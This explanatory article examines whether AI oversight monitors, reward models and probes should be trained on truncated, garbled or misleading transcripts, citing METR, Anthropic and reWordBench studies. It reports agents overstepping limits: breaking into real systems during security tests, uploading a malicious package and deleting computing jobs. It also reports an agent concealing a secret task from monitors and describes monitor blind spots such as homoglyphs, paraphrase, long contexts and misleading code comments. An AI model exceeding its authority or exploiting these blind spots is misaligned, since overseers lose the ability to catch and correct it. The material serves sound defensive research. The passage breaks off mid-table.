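# Should oversight models be trained on the imperfect inputs they will actually receive?

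## What do oversight models read, and what is wrong with it?

An oversight model is an AI system that judges the behaviour of another AI system. Developers rely on such models because AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files, produce far more work than people can check. The oversight model usually reads a transcript of the agent's run, which contains the user's instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issues), the tools' outputs and sometimes the agent's written reasoning.

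Developers often train and test oversight models on short, complete, tidy examples. The records these models receive in use can be very long, cut off, garbled or slanted by the agent under review. Researchers call this gap between training data and real data a distribution shift. Developers can respond by adding the same faults to the training data. Whether that helps depends on the kind of oversight model, the kind of fault, and which errors the developer most needs to avoid.

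### Monitors, reward models and probes

A monitor is a language model that reads a transcript and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. In early results from January 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave each monitor the agent's assigned task, an instruction on what to look for, and the transcript. The monitor returned a probability from 0 to 1 that the run deserved a flag. Other monitors return only yes or no. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) used a prompt similar to one in use at the AI developer Anthropic. The paper's prompt lists categories of harm such as sabotage and deception, presents the transcript, describes legitimate activity that should not count as harmful, and requires "true" or "false" on the first line of the answer.

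Many monitors are general-purpose models with a prompt of this sort and no special training for the job. A developer can also fine-tune a monitor, which means training it further on labelled transcripts, and must then decide whether those transcripts should have the same imperfections as the ones it will receive in use. Prompted monitors raise a weaker form of this question, because someone has to choose the prompt's wording and the cut-off score using some set of examples.

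A reward model takes a request and a response, or a whole transcript, and returns a single quality score. The usual training data are comparisons: for a request x, a person or another model prefers response a to response b. Training then adjusts the reward model r to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response scores two points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way. Developers use the finished model to pick the best of several outputs, or as the signal in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists internal models that generate preference scores for this purpose. A reward model's mistakes can therefore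 change how the agent behaves, whereas a monitor's mistakes let existing behaviour pass.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the watched model's activations rather than text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word). At a chosen layer, a text of T tokens yields T vectors h₁ to h_T. The simplest probe averages them into one vector h̄ and computes σ(w·h̄ + b), where training sets the weights w and the constant b. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes of this type on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons and half harmless. The probes add almost no computation, since the watched model has already produced the activations, and they work well as a first filter in front of a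 stronger classifier.

Averaging can hide a short dangerous passage in a long input, because four dangerous tokens in a text of 1,000 carry only 0.4% of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also scored every token separately and took the highest value reached by a running average that gives half its weight to the newest token. After a stretch of zeros, four consecutive tokens with a score of 1 raise that running average to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.94, however long the text is.

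A probe that runs live alongside the agent is also unaffected by later damage to the stored log. But its input still reflects any typos, ciphers and padding in the text the agent processed.

### How developers review transcripts

Much of this reading happens after the agents have acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the routine at Anthropic and OpenAI, the only companies GovAI knew to have published information about it. Monitors review the transcripts of agents that work inside the company, people examine what the monitors flag, and the developers test the system with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. OpenAI also reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious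 cases. Government evaluators also use AI to read transcripts. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mentions AI tools it built to find cheating in its tests.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One reads only completions, meaning what the agent wrote at a given step, and covers all completions with extended reasoning from the most common agent software. The other also reads the prompt, but it covers only a quarter of that software's steps with consequential tool calls and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. On ordinary traffic, the monitors flag about 1% of what they read. A second stage removes common false alarms, and a summarising tool condenses the rest for researchers, who read about 50 runs a week. When Anthropic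 planted five attack transcripts in a day of traffic, the second stage passed four on to people.

The transcripts are long. Coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, according to Martin and Roger, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely contain any above 100,000. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and in one the model first found the outside system at its 1,816th action. To look for similar cases, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that matched.

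### How to count the errors

The monitor flags transcripts that score above a threshold, and these go on to further review. The miss rate (or false negative rate) is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. The table gives made-up counts for 10,000 transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
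|---|---|---|---|
| Contains misbehaviour | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The miss rate here is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and the false alarm rate is 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Even so, more than half of the 179 flagged transcripts are harmless, because harmless transcripts are far more common. If only one transcript in 10,000 contained misbehaviour, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and still have a 20% chance of missing the one bad case. Reviewers have limited time, so developers hold the false alarm rate down and accept the resulting miss rate.

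Researchers set the threshold using data. METR chose it so that 5% of innocent runs would be flagged, which for one pairing of monitor and agent meant a threshold of 0.12, far below the 0.5 that a newcomer might expect. Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts until each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. These false-alarm rates hold only while the inputs stay similar. If garbled text makes harmless transcripts look odd and raises their scores, false alarms will increase even though the monitor hasn't changed.

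To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. Suppose two bad transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can mislead because it includes performance at false alarm rates that no developer would tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues consider it unreliable at low false alarm rates for this reason, and used a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones.

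### Four kinds of fault

Martin and Roger built some of their long test cases by joining ordinary coding sessions to a transcript in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, the software that blocks unwanted network connections. In a similar hypothetical case, a user asks a coding agent to speed up a web service, and the session runs to 500,000 tokens. About halfway through, among hundreds of routine edits and test runs, the agent issues one command that nobody requested, deleting the firewall rule that protects the customer database. It returns to the speed problem without mentioning the deletion. An oversight model might receive the complete session, a version cut off just before the command, or a garbled version in which the command is partly unreadable.

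**Evidence lost.** The cut-off version is missing the decisive command. Truncation is the most obvious way to lose evidence, but other ordinary practices do it too. A monitor that reads only completions can see the firewall command but can't tell whether the user requested it. Summaries also leave things out, and they can affect which cases people review. In a system for monitoring agents that operate computers, Anthropic attached a harm category to each summary and used the category to choose cases for human review. Developers may redact private data, and some records never reach the monitor. Anthropic let a small minority of employees opt out of monitoring, for example because they handle users' data. Some agents' written reasoning also stays hidden. In METR's tests, hiding GPT-5's reasoning cut the average catch rate from 80% to 52%.

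Sometimes an oversight model has no record to read. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case from Anthropic's report in which an agent outside the logging system deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

**Altered evidence** still covers the event, but in a different form. For example, an encoding error might garble the word "delete" in the firewall command but leave "firewall" readable. Typos, translation and file format changes also alter evidence, though most leave the meaning intact. Deliberate rewriting is harder to classify because it changes the wording and may also lose a detail. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has a smaller model replace passages of 50 to 500 tokens between Claude Fable 5's tool calls with shorter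 paraphrases, to stop competitors from training on the original text. A customer who monitors the agent from outside would then read the paraphrase.

Some inputs contain **irrelevant material**. Every word of the complete firewall session is accurate, but it has only one harmful line among half a million harmless tokens. Anthropic imitates this in its tests by placing 200,000 or 400,000 tokens of ordinary work before an attack. Length harms some monitors more than others. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

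**Faults caused by the watched model.** An agent writes much of its own transcript, so it can shape the evidence without removing any. One of METR's agents had the open task of extracting a password from a small language model and the secret task of copying a certain phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a password, then noted it in the file under "candidate passphrases". Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. An agent can also mislead a monitor without planning to. In the gravest of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its environment was simulated. Anthropic later tested new offline monitors on the transcript and found that they would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

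This last kind of fault poses a different problem for training, because an agent that wants to hide something can put the fault exactly where the evidence is. A network error affects harmful and harmless commands alike, so a developer can estimate its frequency and expect that estimate to hold. Anthropic conceded in April that its monitoring had gaps that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict. It judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them competently, so it treated them as a fixed reduction in the catch rate. That treatment is reasonable only as long as the judgement is correct.

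### Clean, matched and mixed training

Suppose that of every 100 transcripts a monitor receives, 70 are complete, 20 are cut off and 10 are garbled. Clean training uses only complete transcripts with correct labels. Matched training reproduces the faults at the rates found in use, so its training set is also 70% complete, 20% cut off and 10% garbled. Mixed training combines clean and degraded examples in whatever proportions the developer chooses, and may include both an intact and a garbled copy of the same session.

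Matched training requires the developer to know the proportions of different inputs the model will receive, and these change. When Anthropic introduced its paraphrasing, a bug weakened it on one product for a few days, so a training set matched to the intended output would not have matched that product's actual output during that time. Mixed training requires less of this knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues took a similar approach when they varied their synthetic prompts with other languages, ciphers and templates for evading safety training. They then tested the classifiers partly on alterations absent from the training data.

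None of these terms covers errors in the label, the "harmful" or "harmless" verdict attached to each training example. The label can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed training environments in use longer than they should have been. Training a new monitor on those dismissals would teach it to ignore real problems, even if its inputs were complete.

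Degrading an input can also make a correct label misleading. If a developer cuts off the firewall session just before the command and keeps the label "harmful", the monitor learns to flag ordinary work on a slow web service. If the developer changes the label to "harmless", it fits the remaining text but is wrong about what happened in the full run.

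## When does theory favour training on degraded inputs?

A monitor that returns probabilities can avoid the labelling problem with the cut-off firewall session. Perhaps one in a hundred sessions that look like routine work on a slow web service and then break off went on to do harm. The best score for each is then 1%. A monitor can learn that figure from labels that describe the full runs, as long as the developer cuts off harmful and harmless sessions equally often and includes them in realistic proportions. If the developer cut off half of the harmful sessions but only 5% of the harmless ones, the monitor would learn to treat the cut-off itself as suspicious. With a base rate of 1%, it would score cut-off sessions at about 9%.

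### The best judgement from what arrives

Let x be the full transcript, z the version that arrives, and y the fact of whether the run contained misbehaviour. P(y|x) is the probability of misbehaviour given the full transcript. Many different full transcripts could lie behind the same z, and the best prediction from z is an average over them, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(y|z) = E[P(y|x) | z].

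This follows from summing P(y|x, z) · P(x|z) over every possible x. If the fault depends only on the transcript and on chance, z adds no information about y once x is known, so P(y|x, z) equals P(y|x) and the sum is the average above. A random network error meets this condition, but a fault that is itself a clue may not, for example when an agent deliberately withholds records.

*On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) derives the formula for data tables with gaps. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to monitors that read a model's written reasoning but not its final output. The best such monitor averages the verdicts a perfect judge would give to all the outputs the model might produce after that reasoning.

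Matched training aims at this average. Suppose a share p of the transcripts that arrive as z contain misbehaviour, and the model gives them all the score q. With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

If a binary label is positive with probability p and the model predicts q, the slope of the expected log loss with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. With enough examples and a flexible enough model, training on real degraded inputs z therefore leads to P(y|z), the probability of label y given the degraded input. Training on clean inputs x leads to P(y|x), which the developer then applies to z as though z were complete.

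An example from Josse and colleagues shows how a model that is perfect on complete data can go wrong when missing inputs are filled in. The input X is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the outcome is X² plus noise. A model trained on complete data learns X² exactly. In use, X is missing half the time. When it is missing, a program fills in its average, 1/2, and the model predicts 1/4. The right prediction in those cases is the average of X², which is 1/3.

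Josse and colleagues prove that a model trained on clean inputs reaches the best prediction without retraining if the program fills each gap many times with plausible values and averages the model's predictions. The values must have the right distribution, and the chance of a gap must depend only on data that are always visible. For a transcript, that would mean writing many plausible versions of the missing stretch, with attacks in some of them at the correct, very low rate. Another option is to put the same placeholder in every gap, in both training and use. A flexible model then learns what the placeholder stands for, which amounts to matched training.

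Training cannot restore evidence that z lacks. If an attack and an honest run are identical up to the point where the log breaks off, every monitor must give the two cut-off logs the same score. Anwar and colleagues show that reading the reasoning as well as the prompt can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(2I), compared with reading the prompt alone. Here I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the misbehaviour beyond what the prompt reveals.

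### One warning sign, three faults

Suppose 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour. One warning sign, such as a command that switches off a security control, appears in 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 complete transcripts, 90 of the 100 bad ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones contain the sign. The probability of misbehaviour is 90/189, or 0.476, when the sign is present, and 10/9,811, or 0.0010, when it is absent. A model trained on complete transcripts learns these two probabilities.

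Suppose the relevant part of the log is missing from half of the transcripts, at random, and nothing marks the gap. On average, 45 bad transcripts still show the sign and 55 don't. There are now 9,905.5 transcripts without a sign, so the probability that one of them is bad is 0.0056. The averaging formula gives the same answer, because about 0.95% of these transcripts originally had a sign and should score 0.476, while the rest should score 0.0010. The clean-trained model still gives all of them 0.0010, whereas matched training raises the score to 0.0056 because the absence of a sign is now weaker evidence that a transcript is good.

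Garbling can also have the opposite effect. Suppose it removes no real signs but adds a false sign to 5% of the transcripts that lack one. That affects about 490 harmless transcripts and, on average, half a bad one. The sign now appears in about 680 transcripts, of which 90.5 are bad, so a transcript with the sign has a 0.133 probability of being bad. The clean-trained model still gives it a score of 0.476, which is more than three times too high. Matched training lowers that score.

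Finally, suppose half of the logs lose the relevant part, as in the first example, but the logging software marks where it is missing. A model can then treat the two groups separately. The probability is the 1% base rate when the part is missing and 0.10% when it is intact and shows no sign. The earlier figure of 0.56% was a weighted average of these two.

| What arrives | Sign | No sign | Part marked as missing | Best possible AUROC |
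|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete transcripts | 0.476 | 0.0010 | – | 0.95 |
| Half lost, unmarked | 0.476 | 0.0056 | – | 0.72 |
| False signs added | 0.133 | 0.0010 | – | 0.92 |
| Half lost, marked | 0.476 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | 0.83 |

In the unmarked cases, matched training corrects the probabilities but doesn't improve AUROC. Both the clean-trained and the matched model rank transcripts with the sign above those without it, which is the only sensible order when there is a single sign. Marking the gaps does improve the ranking, because the model can then place transcripts with a gap below those with the sign and above those that the monitor read in full without finding it.

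Marking the gaps also makes the loss rate less important. Without marks, the probability to assign after "no sign" depends on how often evidence disappears. It is 0.19% if a tenth of the logs lose the relevant part and 0.91% if nine tenths do. With marks, the figures of 1% and 0.10% hold at any loss rate. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proves this in general for losses that are random or depend only on data that are always visible. A developer who marks the gaps needs some examples of them in training, but doesn't need to match how often they occur in use.

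Unmarked gaps are common in routine records. Zhou and colleagues found that a healthcare provider's records in one American region listed 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated. According to public health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider had added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share could have risen suddenly without any change in the patients, and a model trained on the old records would have made errors on the new ones.

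When a model combines several pieces of evidence, an unmarked gap can do much more damage. Zhou and colleagues give an example where a predictor trained on complete data does worse than always guessing the average, because one of its two inputs is missing. An agent monitor could have the same problem if it estimates unauthorised deletions by counting all deletions and subtracting those the user requested. If the user's requests are missing from the log, the monitor subtracts zero, and every large clean-up looks like an attack. If the standard deviation of requested deletions is ten times that of unauthorised ones, the monitor's average squared error is at least 100 times that of always guessing the average. Matched training would teach the monitor to give the raw count about a hundredth of its former weight and to rely on other evidence.

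### When a corrected probability changes the decision

A more accurate probability matters in practice only if it moves a transcript across the flagging threshold. Let a false alarm cost F and a miss cost M, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If misbehaviour has probability p, flagging the transcript costs (1 − p)F on average and letting it pass costs pM. Flagging is the better choice when (1 − p)F ≤ pM, which rearranges to

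p ≥ F / (F + M).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. This matters here because reviewing a bad transcript is the correct decision but still takes reviewers' time. If every review costs 1 and a miss costs M, the threshold becomes 1/M.

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the simpler formula gives a threshold of 0.2. In the example with false signs, the clean-trained model scores transcripts with the sign at 0.476 and flags them, but their true probability of being bad is 0.133, so they should pass. For every 10,000 transcripts, flagging those with the sign produces 589 false alarms, a loss of 589. Letting them pass misses 90.5 bad transcripts, a loss of 362.

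When the loss is unmarked, matched training doesn't change any decisions at the 0.2 threshold, because both models' scores for transcripts without a sign (0.0010 and 0.0056) are far below it. But a developer who worries about sabotage is unlikely to consider a miss only four times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 300 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.0033. The clean-trained model still flags only the transcripts with a sign, and its errors are equivalent to about 16,550 false alarms. The matched model scores even the transcripts without a sign at 0.0056, so it flags everything and raises 9,900 false alarms. If the logs mark their gaps, the best policy is to flag the transcripts that show the sign and those with a missing part, which reduces the total to the equivalent of about 6,500 false alarms.

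Reviewers have too little time for a monitor to flag every transcript, or even half of them. If degraded inputs make all the scores too high or too low, a developer can correct for this by setting the flagging threshold on real degraded inputs, without retraining the monitor. Retraining can help more when the faults change how transcripts should be ranked, as in the deletion example.

### Evidence that arrives blurred

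Some faults make evidence less precise without removing it. Statisticians have a simple model of this called regression dilution. Suppose an outcome rises by β for every unit of a feature x, so that its regression line has slope β. The available measurement is w = x + u, where u is random error unrelated to x. A line fitted to w has a flatter slope,

β · σₓ² / (σₓ² + σᵤ²),

where σₓ² is the variance of the feature and σᵤ² is the variance of the error. The fraction is called the reliability ratio. If β is 2, σₓ² is 3 and σᵤ² is 1, the ratio is 0.75 and the fitted slope is 1.5.

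A slope of 1.5 is right for new data with the same amount of noise. An extreme measurement is extreme partly because of its error, so a good prediction gives it less weight. In this example, the noise adds 3 to the average squared error with a slope of 1.5, and 4 with the "true" slope of 2. On clean data, the flatter slope adds 0.75 to the error, while a slope of 2 adds nothing. A model trained on noisy inputs therefore makes predictions that are too close to the average when it receives clean ones.

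Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a disease. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, they simulated training and test sets of 2,000 patients each and varied the noise in both. They reported the calibration slope, which compares predicted with actual log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). A slope of 1 is correct, and a lower one means that the predictions are too extreme. In models with one predictor and purely random noise, the median slope was 1.00 when training and test data were equally noisy, and 0.38 when the test data were noisier. At a slope of 0.38, a predicted risk of 95% corresponds to a true risk of about 75%, if half of all patients have the disease. When the test data were cleaner than the training data, the slope rose to 3.1, so a predicted risk of 60% corresponded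 to a true risk of about 78%.

The models trained on noisier data ranked cases better on the cleaner test data, with an average AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.66 on similarly noisy data, even though their probabilities were badly off. With a single predictor, noise in the training data hardly affects the order, so the quality of the ranking depends on the inputs being ranked. A developer who looks only at AUROC could therefore miss the errors in the probabilities.

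Testing on clean data would also hide this problem. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, point out that when predictors are measured the same way in the training and test data but differently in practice, researchers have to infer how the model will perform in use. Likewise, even if a monitor has excellent results on held-out synthetic transcripts, researchers still have to infer how it will perform on the transcripts it receives in deployment.

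Noise in training also limits how sharply a model reacts to its inputs. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the effect of adding small random disturbances to a neural network's inputs while keeping the labels. Let f(x) be the network's output, t the label and ξ the disturbance, with mean zero and variance η² for each input, independent across inputs. The gradient ∇f lists how steeply the output changes with each input. For small ξ,

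f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f(x) + a curvature term.

Put this into the squared error ½(f − t)² and average over the disturbances. The terms with a single ξ cancel, which leaves

½(f(x) − t)² + ½η²|∇f(x)|² + a term with the curvature multiplied by f(x) − t.

At the best fit, the network's output is almost equal to the average label for each input, so the last term is negligible. Training with small noise is then equivalent to clean training plus a penalty on steepness, which favours smooth functions. For a straight line f = βx, the penalty is ½η²β², and minimising the total multiplies the clean slope by σₓ²/(σₓ² + η²). This shrinkage is regression dilution, which is therefore a special case of Bishop's result.

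Bishop also gives the penalty for the loss used with yes-or-no labels, which is ½η²|∇f|²/(f(1 − f)). For the simple probe σ(w·h̄ + b), this equals ½η² f(1 − f)|w|². Training with small noise in the averaged activations therefore shrinks the probe's weights, and the effect comes mostly from examples the probe scores near 0.5. The factor f(1 − f) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and only about 0.01 at a score of 0.01.

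The result is less useful for monitors that read text, because words don't change in small steps. Replacing "allow" with "deny" in a firewall rule takes a few keystrokes but reverses the meaning, and losing the command altogether isn't a small disturbance either. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, show more generally that a network trained with input noise learns the true function averaged over the noise, so a sharp step in the right answer becomes a gradual slope. They also note that the network needs many more presentations of the examples to average out the noise. The penalty applies to every steep change, including those that separate a subtle attack from ordinary work, so training on noise might teach a model to overlook misbehaviour.

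### How closely the proportions need to match

Training on faults in their real proportions isn't always best. González and Abu-Mostafa (2015), in *Mismatched Training and Test Distributions Can Outperform Matched Ones*, showed that a deliberate mismatch can improve performance on new data. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Shift is Good*, found the same in many settings with several kinds of data, even when learning about one kind doesn't help with the others.

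For example, suppose a model receives the stream of 70% complete, 20% cut-off and 10% garbled transcripts, and its error on each kind is inversely proportional to the number of training examples of that kind. The average error is then lowest when the training shares are proportional to the square roots of the real shares, which gives 52% complete, 28% cut-off and 20% garbled examples. With this mix, the average error is about 15% lower than when the training shares match the real ones. With 1,000 examples, matching the real shares would mean using 700 complete transcripts and only 100 garbled ones, and adding another garbled example would then reduce the average error more than adding another complete one.

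This freedom exists only if the model can recognise which kind of input it has. If a fault leaves no trace, training with a different proportion of faulty inputs than the model will receive in use changes the probability it learns, as the varying loss rates showed. For such faults, the developer should match the two proportions or correct the scores afterwards.

A mismatch between training and use is easier to correct in the share of bad transcripts than in the share of faults. With equal numbers of bad and harmless transcripts in training, the probability that a transcript with the warning sign is bad would be 0.9/0.91, or 0.989, whereas the correct figure at a base rate of 1% is 0.476. Elkan gives an exact adjustment, which is easiest to apply to the odds, p/(1 − p). The odds in training are 90 to 1. Before the transcript is read, the real odds of misbehaviour are 1 to 99 rather than the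 1 to 1 used in training, so the training odds are divided by 99. This gives odds of 0.909, or a probability of 0.476. The adjustment requires that bad transcripts look the same in training and in use, and that harmless ones do too. Garbling breaks that requirement. In the example with false signs, it raises the share of harmless transcripts that show the sign from 1% to about 6%, which no change of base rate can correct.

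Mixed training can also weaken performance on some inputs, as research on removing noise from images illustrates. According to *One Size Fits All* (2020), a model trained at one noise level works best at that level. Researchers often train a single model on all levels equally, but it can do much worse than a specialised model at some levels, usually the lowest. The paper considers using more low-noise and fewer high-noise examples to even out performance. By analogy, a monitor trained on equal numbers of mildly and severely damaged transcripts might lose accuracy on the nearly clean ones.

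### When clean training is enough

Clean training is enough when every full transcript that could have produced z deserves the same score and the model already gives z that score. Suppose an encoding error garbles the word "delete" in the firewall command, but the tool's output still shows the deletion because it lists the rules before and after. A monitor built on a large language model has probably seen plenty of corrupted text, and it may read the transcript correctly without special training. A small probe trained only on clean examples is less likely to do so.

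Either condition can fail without the other. A session cut off before the harmful command is normal, readable text, so the monitor processes it easily but scores it too low. In a harmless session with corrupted characters, all the evidence may be intact, yet a monitor trained on clean inputs may mistake the odd characters for a hidden message and raise a false alarm. Training on degraded examples can correct the score in both cases. It can also recover the judgement that the full transcript would support in the corrupted session, but not in the cut-off one, where the harmful command is missing.

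Developers can test both conditions. To see whether a model ignores a fault, they can damage copies of real transcripts and compare the scores it gives the intact and damaged versions, which requires no labels. If the scores differ, they can check whether the evidence survived by training a second model on damaged copies with labels from the full runs. If the second model does as well on damaged transcripts as the original does on intact ones, the evidence survived and the original was failing to use it.

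Input faults may not be a monitor's main weakness, though. Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall of a real reasoning monitor to two errors. The monitor may misjudge which output will follow from the reasoning, or it may fail to recognise misbehaviour even when it knows the output. Training on samples from the watched model can reduce the first error. They recommend addressing the second with a more capable monitor, more computation for each judgement, or better ways of eliciting its judgement. They expect the second error to dominate with current models, which have a limited ability to hide meaning in their reasoning, and they cite cases where misleading excuses distracted monitors.

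## Do reward models improve when trained on reworded and noisy text?

Reward models trained on reworded text usually make fewer mistakes when scoring altered text. They also tend to make more mistakes on clean text, so the overall benefit depends on how common the alterations are in use. So far, training on failures that researchers deliberately searched for has protected models more and reduced clean accuracy less, though it can triple the computation required. Most of the experiments use single chat responses, which are far shorter than an agent's transcript.

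### Small changes, large errors

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on altered versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model gets an item right if it prefers the better response. Seven of the models score each response and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models with 8 or 70 billion parameters that read both responses and name the better one.

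The researchers then altered the items in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as putting quotation marks around the text or a random Twitter handle at the end. Others imitate the faults of real inputs, including typos, paraphrases, and text machine-translated into Spanish and back. The rest apply only to code, maths or safety items.

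In the maths items, the correct solution always put its final answer in a box, and the wrong solution always put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from above 95% to 73%. Eight of the other models lost between 2 and 19 percentage points, and one gained a point. The models had apparently learned to reward the boxed format as well as correct mathematics.

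The table gives the accuracy of that model and of a much larger one, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, before and after some of the changes.

| Change | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos in 30% of words, using neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
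| Maths answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "Bad" after every line of code in both responses | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "Bad" in the correct code, "good" in the wrong code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

How bad text looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers a reward model's accuracy. Typos are obvious but reduce these two models' accuracy only slightly. Replacing a Latin "e" with a Cyrillic one makes no visible difference, but the model receives a different symbol, and accuracy falls almost to the 50% expected from random guessing.

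The code comments matter more for oversight. They do not affect what a program does, and they do not change the ranking when both responses carry the same comment. But when the wrong program contains a comment praising it and the correct program contains one criticising it, both models usually choose the wrong program. An agent that writes comments in its own code could exploit this weakness.

In most of these cases the changed text still contains the evidence, so the model loses accuracy because it fails to use it. Some of the changes that imitate real faults may be exceptions, because a paraphrase or a deleted word can alter the meaning. Wu and colleagues also found that a high score on clean text didn't reliably identify the most robust model. Of the seven scoring models, the one that did best on clean text no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 changes.

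### Three ways to train on the same data

Wu and colleagues next trained their own reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations with quality ratings. Each response y to a prompt x has a rating s, so these models learn to predict ratings and don't need pairs of responses. (HelpSteer2 actually has five ratings per response, which the researchers combined into one score when using the model.) The standard scheme minimises the average of

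(r(x, y) − s)².

For the other two schemes, the language model Llama 3 70B wrote a paraphrase ỹ of every response. Paraphrase augmentation treats the paraphrase as another example with the same rating:

(r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)².

The third scheme never compares the paraphrase with the rating. It adds a penalty for giving the two versions different scores:

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

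The constant α sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiments use α = 10.

Suppose the rating is 4. One model scores the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 2.5, while another scores both 3. The first model has the lower standard loss, 0.25 compared with 1. With augmentation, the losses are 2.5 and 2, so the second model does slightly better. With the penalty, they are 10.25 and 1. The penalty therefore favours equal scores even when the score for the original text becomes less accurate.

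Augmentation also discourages different scores, though much more weakly. If m is the average of the two scores, the augmentation loss equals

2(m − s)² + ½(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The difference between the scores has a quarter of the weight of the error in their average. In the penalty scheme, the difference has ten times the weight of the error on the original.

A strong penalty is risky if paraphrasing removes something that deserves credit. Suppose precise wording is worth one extra point and a share q of paraphrases lose it. If the model awards β points for it, and everything else stays fixed, the average loss from this one feature is

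(1 − β)² + αqβ²,

which is smallest when β = 1/(1 + αq). With α = 10, a feature that one paraphrase in ten destroys gets only half the credit it deserves. This may be one reason why the penalty reduces accuracy on clean text.

### Why a smaller drop can hide a worse model

Wu and colleagues compared the three schemes on the four parts of RewardBench. Chat contains ordinary conversations, Chat Hard contains pairs of responses that differ subtly, Safety tests whether the model scores a refusal higher when refusing is appropriate, and Reasoning covers code and maths. The drop is accuracy on unaltered text minus accuracy on altered text, in percentage points.

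| Part | Training | Clean | Altered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| | Augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 12.2 |
| | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| | Augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
| | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| | Augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 7.2 |
| | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 |
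| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |
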